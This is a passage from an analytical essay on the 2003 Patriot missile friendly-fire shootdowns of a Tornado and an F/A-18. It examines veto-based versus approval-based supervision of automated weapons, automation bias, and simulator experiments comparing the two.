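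A reply from the Tornado's IFF equipment would have prevented the launch. The crew interrogated it but got no answer. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's encrypted Mode 4 before engine start, but the board concluded that it had since developed a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they might not have helped if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power.

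The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, and they lacked the wider air picture that might have helped them recognize the Tornado. To veto the launch, a superior with that picture would have had to learn of the target and respond through the same relay.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had, possibly because they count from different moments. The British board put it at about one minute, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. Ten seconds is barely enough to read a screen. With a minute, the crew could have waited, and the board found that waiting would probably have been enough, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

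Waiting would have prevented the launch only in semiautomatic mode, and the public accounts don't settle whether the battery was in that mode. The British summary describes a crew that decided to fire and launched the missile, while Hawley attributes the shootdown to the automatic mode.

The American investigators blamed the Tornado's IFF. They found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but its eight contributory factors included the rules themselves and the Army's training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

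### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot. In effect, they had added command by approval to a system that worked by negation.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* with another F/A-18. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, a Patriot crew mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, whose staff also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected the aircraft, and its crew concluded that a missile was heading for them. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S.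 Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all the operators "increasingly confident".

The agreement among the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radars, which could have misled several batteries at once. Riggs's unnamed Army sources said that the screen at the second battery, Echo, showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The symbol did not resemble the false tracks the soldiers had seen before, and intelligence officers had predicted chemical attacks in that area. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at a missile's speed or an aircraft's, but the battery launched its interceptors before anyone checked.

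According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command center ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the battery should prepare. The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the battery was in that mode or had forgotten.

Other accounts support the sequence. Riggs's sources described an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automated launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's finding that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for doing so. The director's intention is less certain. The Washington Post reported that the center ordered the launch, and Central Command wrote that the staff had to launch a missile quickly. Only Hawley says the director meant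 to prepare and not to fire. Hawley had read the inquiry documents, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the investigators must have relied heavily on memory.

If Hawley is right, the director understood the change of status as an order to get ready, but it also removed the last obstacle to the computer firing. The soldiers in the truck could still have stopped the engagement, but the information from their own screen, another battery and their headquarters all seemed to show that a missile was coming.

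White radioed that he had seen the launches and tried to evade the missiles. His father later said that they reached him in less than ten seconds. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley called this hindsight. If the father's figure is right, the director had less than ten seconds to notice a launch he did not expect, realize that the target was false and get an order to the battery. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

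Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired on an aircraft. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. In his reconstruction, it searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. To veto the shot, an operator would have had to doubt the track itself, because the screen showed no aircraft there to recognize.

Other crews held fire. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's system reclassified the aircraft flying with White from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had time to check the flight data first. The next day, while Echo was out of contact with the command center, its radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The officers had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, and they did not fire. Both accounts come from Riggs's unnamed sources.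 They suggest that a veto is much easier to use when officers have some extra time or a recent reason to suspect the system.

### Two engagements in eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The mistaken engagements were 18 percent of the total, but 11 is too few to give a reliable rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

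The share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft also depends on how few real targets there were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the nine enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. Patriot crews shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 sorties. Had they shot down one for every 4,500, about half of all engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. A system can therefore identify almost every aircraft correctly and still have a large share of its engagements be against friendly ones.

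The figure also excludes the occasions when crews rightly held fire. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks, so soldiers must have ignored or rejected nearly all of them, but nobody has published a count. The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly fire incident, in which an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery. According to NBC News, he believed its radar had targeted his plane. His missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody.

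### What a veto asks of an operator

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews whose work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" could be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley answered that people are very bad at this kind of supervision. They cannot stay alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and when something does, they need more time to work out the situation than they have.

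The Army had made the job harder by reducing its crews' experience and training after 1991. Its own board criticized the "rote drills" that remained and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Trainers judged soldiers by whether they completed the procedures, and the prevailing culture was to trust the system without question.

Drills prepare soldiers reasonably well for an ordinary day in automatic mode, when they set up the equipment, watch and follow procedure. To veto a launch soundly, an operator also has to know which measurements the computer based its label on, which friendly aircraft could produce the same measurements, and where to find the data that would expose the error. It also helps to know which aircraft are due home that night. The operator then has to overrule a machine that is usually right. Automation removes the routine practice that used to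 give people this knowledge, so an automated system can need better operators than a manual one.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley estimated that it takes several years of full-time work to become merely competent at such a job, while the Army's personnel system kept moving soldiers to other assignments. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew was "a de facto fully automated system".

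Hawley was not neutral, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software, and called for more operator control. It gave equal prominence to two other faults: IFF Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and air defense units shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone".

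Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, assigns the main responsibility to the procurement officials and contractors who made the earlier choices about software development. The Tornado shootdown supports this view, since narrower classification criteria might have kept the wrong label off the screen. Both explanations fit what Hawley reported in 2007. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, and the developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could.

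### What changed afterward

The most drastic remedy came immediately after White's death, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was not tested in that war. Hawley thought that ballistic missiles would often arrive before a battery could get approval, and that the rule "took Patriot out of the fight". The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

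The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. It serves the same purpose as the improvised standby, but without the risk that an order that sounds like preparation could lead to a launch. The Army also changed the chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions, and used scenarios like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's labels.

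Improving operators' judgment proved harder than improving their controls. Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school tried out training built around difficult cases and expert instructors. The results were positive, and units could later acquire the simulators, but the Army largely dropped the teaching method. Hawley reported that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of software meant to correct the problems of 2003.

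The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found in its 2007 report that the new software required more expertise for some tasks than the Army's training standard provided. In 2014 DOT&E wrote that training remained inadequate for complex engagements, that there was no money to fix it, and that managers had accepted the risk to the coming test. DOT&E reported the same inadequacy in 2017, although Patriot had hit all five targets in that year's main test. These findings concern tests, and it is unclear how much the changes reduced the danger to friendly aircraft in war.

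Other proposals would reduce how often operators need to veto a launch. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted controllers to check every aircraft's IFF after takeoff, and he wanted cockpit warnings for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board asked for safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### The case for firing quickly

By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were assigned to protect, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Riggs reported that Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting about 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometer every second, so it would come about 60 km closer while a crew spent a minute checking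 its identity. A single hit on a crowded camp, especially with the chemical warhead that officers feared, could have killed many more people than the two mistaken engagements did.

Hawley accepts much of this. He thinks that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high degree of automation, and that operators who distrust the system too much can also fail. He objects to using the same settings and habits everywhere. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that the automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq's nine missiles were spread over 30 days in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

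The argument for speed is also weak in the Tornado's case. The radar and its crew deserved protection from the supposed missile, but the board thought that the computer was checking for weapons Iraq was not known to have. In the F/A-18's case, the useful check was to look at the target's speed. If that took five seconds, a real missile would have come 5 km closer, which a crew might accept with one missile coming but perhaps not with ten.

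In June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, and American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated the attack without casualties, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched* that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base with two batteries, and that the oldest was a 28-year-old captain. Satellite images indicated that aircraft had left the base beforehand. Because missiles were coming in and probably few friendly aircraft were nearby, these crews needed the judgment that Hawley wanted to teach much less than the crews of 2003 did.

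## Experiments that compare approving with vetoing

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, operators failed to stop a computer, but the accidents don't show whether the operators would have done better if the computer had needed their permission. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to answer that question with simulator experiments. They call it *management by consent* when the machine acts only if a person approves, and *management by exception* when it acts unless a person vetoes the action.

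Approving and vetoing are both steps on a ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank, two engineers at MIT, drew up in 1978. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. At step 7 it acts first and informs the person afterward. Command by negation covers steps 6 and 7. A captain who sends a UNODIR message an hour ahead is at step 6, and a warfare commander who fires and reports seconds later is at step 7. The experiments tested step 6, so their supervisors always had a chance to object before the computer acted, but a superior under the Navy's rule is not guaranteed that chance.

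### What the default changes

Suppose a computer proposes 100 engagements, of which 95 are right, and the mistakes are spread evenly. The operator has time to check 60 and judges them all correctly. Under consent, which requires approval for each engagement, the other 40 never happen and the force loses 38 good shots. Under exception, which lets engagements proceed unless vetoed, all 40 go ahead and two hit the wrong target. Exception is the better rule unless one wrong shot does more harm than 19 missed ones. The 19 is 95 divided by 5, so it stays the same however many proposals the operator checks. If the operator has time to check everything, the two rules give the same result.

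That calculation assumes that people check as carefully when they need only object as when they have to agree. One reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, for instance by accepting a wrong recommendation without looking for evidence against it. When an operator need only object, a wrong recommendation accepted this way goes ahead without the operator doing anything. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A supervisor may therefore feel less responsible for a shot he failed to stop than for one he approved.

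Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI programs that carry out long tasks. The programs request permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. An operator in that state lets through wrong shots just as one who never vetoes does, so with enough requests, management by consent works like management by exception but takes more button presses. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from software work, but military users also face many decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command used an AI-enabled system called Maven in the war against Iran to bring targets to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues don't report how often commanders refused a target.

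### The early drone and Tomahawk studies

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent (approving the automation's actions) and exception (vetoing them). Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that operators performed best and understood the situation best under consent. Ruff and a larger group of colleagues found no such difference in a second study in 2004. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that both studies applied one level of automation to the whole job, from steering to weapons, which makes it hard to tell which task benefited.

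Meanwhile Cummings was working on the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can send to a new target in flight. Cummings describes a simulator with two screens. One shows the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other helps the controller choose which missile to redirect. Tests of an early decision aid for this job showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily make the controllers perform better.

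### Four drones and a 30-second veto

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a more detailed experiment that Boeing funded at MIT. The 12 participants were 20 to 42 years old. Nine were Air Force officers or members of an officer training program, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones. Each trained for 90 to 120 minutes, then supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour missions against 19 targets.

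Seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a drone breakdown, interrupted one mission, and 13 interrupted the other. The researchers gave each participant one of four kinds of computer support, so only three people used each kind.

| Support | What the computer did | Who armed and fired | Score in the busy mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | Operator | Not significantly different from the veto group |
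| Passive | Drew the schedule as a colored timeline | Operator | Not significantly different from the veto group |
| Active | Also predicted busy periods and suggested delaying targets | Operator | Significantly lower than the veto group |
| Super-active | Drew the timeline, then armed and fired by itself | Computer, unless the operator vetoed | Highest average |

In the super-active version, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, showing the target, the action and a countdown, and the operator could veto the action. The computer followed the rules of engagement without error, but its plan could go out of date. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by sending a red text message with a sound alert, and the operator then had to keep the drones from attacking it.

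All four groups scored about the same in the quieter mission, and the veto group did at least as well as the other groups in the busy one. In the busy mission, the veto group's drones spent the least time waiting for attention. Its members seemed to understand the current situation best, though they were no better at predicting what would happen next.

The experiment did not really compare the veto with approval, though its result seems to favor the veto. Mitchell and colleagues left out step 5 of the scale because they thought it too similar to the steps on either side. In the three other groups, the operators fired the weapons themselves. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the nearest thing to consent, but it gave advice about the schedule, not about whether to shoot. It did badly for an unrelated reason. The display highlighted crowded periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and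 operators became absorbed in asking for later deadlines to relieve them, often until the last possible moment, while their drones needed attention elsewhere.

### Eight wrong targets

Operators attacked a cancelled target eight times, once in the quiet mission and seven times in the busy one. According to the summary of the 2005 report, the veto group made more of these mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that its members had become complacent and let the computer fire without checking the updated orders. They warn that management by exception may not be acceptable where a wrong automatic action would have very serious consequences.

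The sample is too small to support this. The test comparing the four groups gave a p-value of 0.878, so differences at least this large would turn up by chance most of the time if the kind of support made no difference. Each group had nominally nine chances to make the mistake in the busy mission, and distinguishing an error rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent would take about 200 per group. The manual group also made more of these errors than the two middle groups, and complacency about automatic firing can't explain its errors because its members had fired every weapon themselves.

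Lapses of attention show up more clearly. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed something caused 72 percent of the drones' waiting time in the busy mission and 63 percent in the quiet one. Automatic firing removed some of the work but perhaps not much of the mental load. Workload ratings did not differ between the four kinds of support, and the veto group was about as slow as the manual group to answer questions from headquarters, a common measure of spare attention. Mitchell and colleagues think the veto group had to work harder to keep track of actions it was not carrying out. This fits the suspicion that a veto saves an admiral less attention than it seems to.

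One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six. An admiral with too many subordinates to follow might also do better by watching the one or two most likely to make a serious mistake, though two operators' results are weak evidence for this.

### Consent means several things

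Studies are hard to compare partly because researchers use "consent" for different arrangements. *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio* (Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi, 2009) defines consent as the operator selecting the task and exception as the computer selecting it. The two conditions therefore differ in who makes the choice as well as in who has to speak up.

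Dutch designers of a warship's command center use the word in yet another way. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes a scheme in which the officer and the computer separately assess every tracked aircraft and ship. At the "advice" level, the officer can look up the computer's assessment. At "consent", the computer warns the officer when the two assessments differ. At "veto", it acts on its own assessment and notifies the officer, who can intervene. At "system", it handles the track alone.

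The warning seems the most valuable part for anyone with a veto. An officer who sees only the computer's label has nothing to compare it with, but one who forms a separate view may disagree with it. On *Vincennes* the crew had labeled the track an F-14 while the computers held a civil code and a rising altitude. A program that compared the two might have warned of the mismatch, although someone would still have had to notice the warning.

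The Dutch scheme also moves tracks from the officer to the computer as the officer becomes overloaded. It includes a safety net for single threats, such as an unengaged missile that has come within a set distance. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports a test of this kind of automation with eight naval officers in a realistic command center. Efficiency rose by 60 percent overall, and the researchers found no harmful side effects. The officers were doing something close to their real work, but the test measured the value of shifting work to the computer and did not compare approving with vetoing. If the computer takes over tracks at the "veto" level, the officer has the most automatic decisions to supervise when there is least time to supervise them.

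### Cadets and civilians, 2025

The newest military experiment tested how people respond to advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to look for three features, such as the shape of the tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

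In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The cadets' 3.9 percent is out of 516 rounds, and they would have had about 524 easier rounds with an AI adviser in total, since each cadet saw five easier rounds and four of the nine versions of the test had an AI adviser. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of civilians followed it.

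The same problem affects their other result, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answers.

The researchers credit military education and exposure to AI for the cadets' resistance, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may instead have resisted because they were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, little better than chance. It is fairly sensible for someone who is guessing to take advice. However, the difference between the groups remained after the statistical analysis adjusted for practice scores.

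Other recent work also suggests that experiments with inexperienced participants overstate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. When specialists did tasks close to their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But training doesn't remove it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes that a system's interface contributes to the bias even among pilots. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more of these errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good air defense system is right nearly all the time, so its operators work under the condition that produced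 more errors.

Unlike an operator with a veto, the cadets gave their own answer before they heard the advice, and keeping it required no initiative. An operator supervising an automatic weapon sees the computer's label first and must act to overrule it. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure failures to act, the failures that matter most under command by negation.

### From the simulator to the ship

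Vetoing worked as well as or better than the alternatives when the operator had up to 30 seconds' notice, a clear display of what was about to happen, and a computer that followed its rules correctly. Some engagements at sea meet those conditions. There is time for a 30-second countdown during a distant bomber raid, but not when a supersonic missile appears at the radar horizon.

The MIT operators also had an easier kind of error to catch, because a message told them which targets to spare. The crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* had to discover that their own identification was wrong. The MIT missions lasted half an hour, with an event every few minutes, so they couldn't test vigilance over a long, empty watch, which is where Hawley expected Patriot crews to fail. The participants earned $10 an hour, with a $50 prize for the best score, and were in no danger. Fear might sharpen a crew's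 attention or narrow it, and the experiments don't show which.

The simulator experiments may understate how well sailors would use a veto, because a trained watch team knows its equipment far better than someone with two hours' instruction. Training helps less if it rewards quick obedience to the computer, as the Army's did before 2003.

In all these experiments a person supervises a machine, whereas an admiral supervises other officers. No published experiment seems to have given the same supervisor a human subordinate in one trial and an automatic system in another. The closest result is from West Point, where cadets changed their answers after 6.5 percent of recommendations labeled as an AI's and 6.1 percent of those labeled as a human analyst's, a difference that could easily be chance. The adviser's reputation had a larger effect. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time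 when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested and trained, and 4.6 percent when told its training was unfinished.

But the "human analyst" was only a label, and there was nobody to question. An admiral can ask a captain why he thinks the aircraft is hostile and hear doubt in his reply. The admiral may also hesitate to overrule a respected colleague in front of others, but would not have that worry with a computer. A useful experiment would give experienced officers the same tracks, the same mistakes to catch and the same 30 seconds to respond. A captain on the radio would propose half the engagements and a program would propose the other half. In half of each group, the shot would need the officer's approval, and in the rest it would go ahead unless the officer objected.
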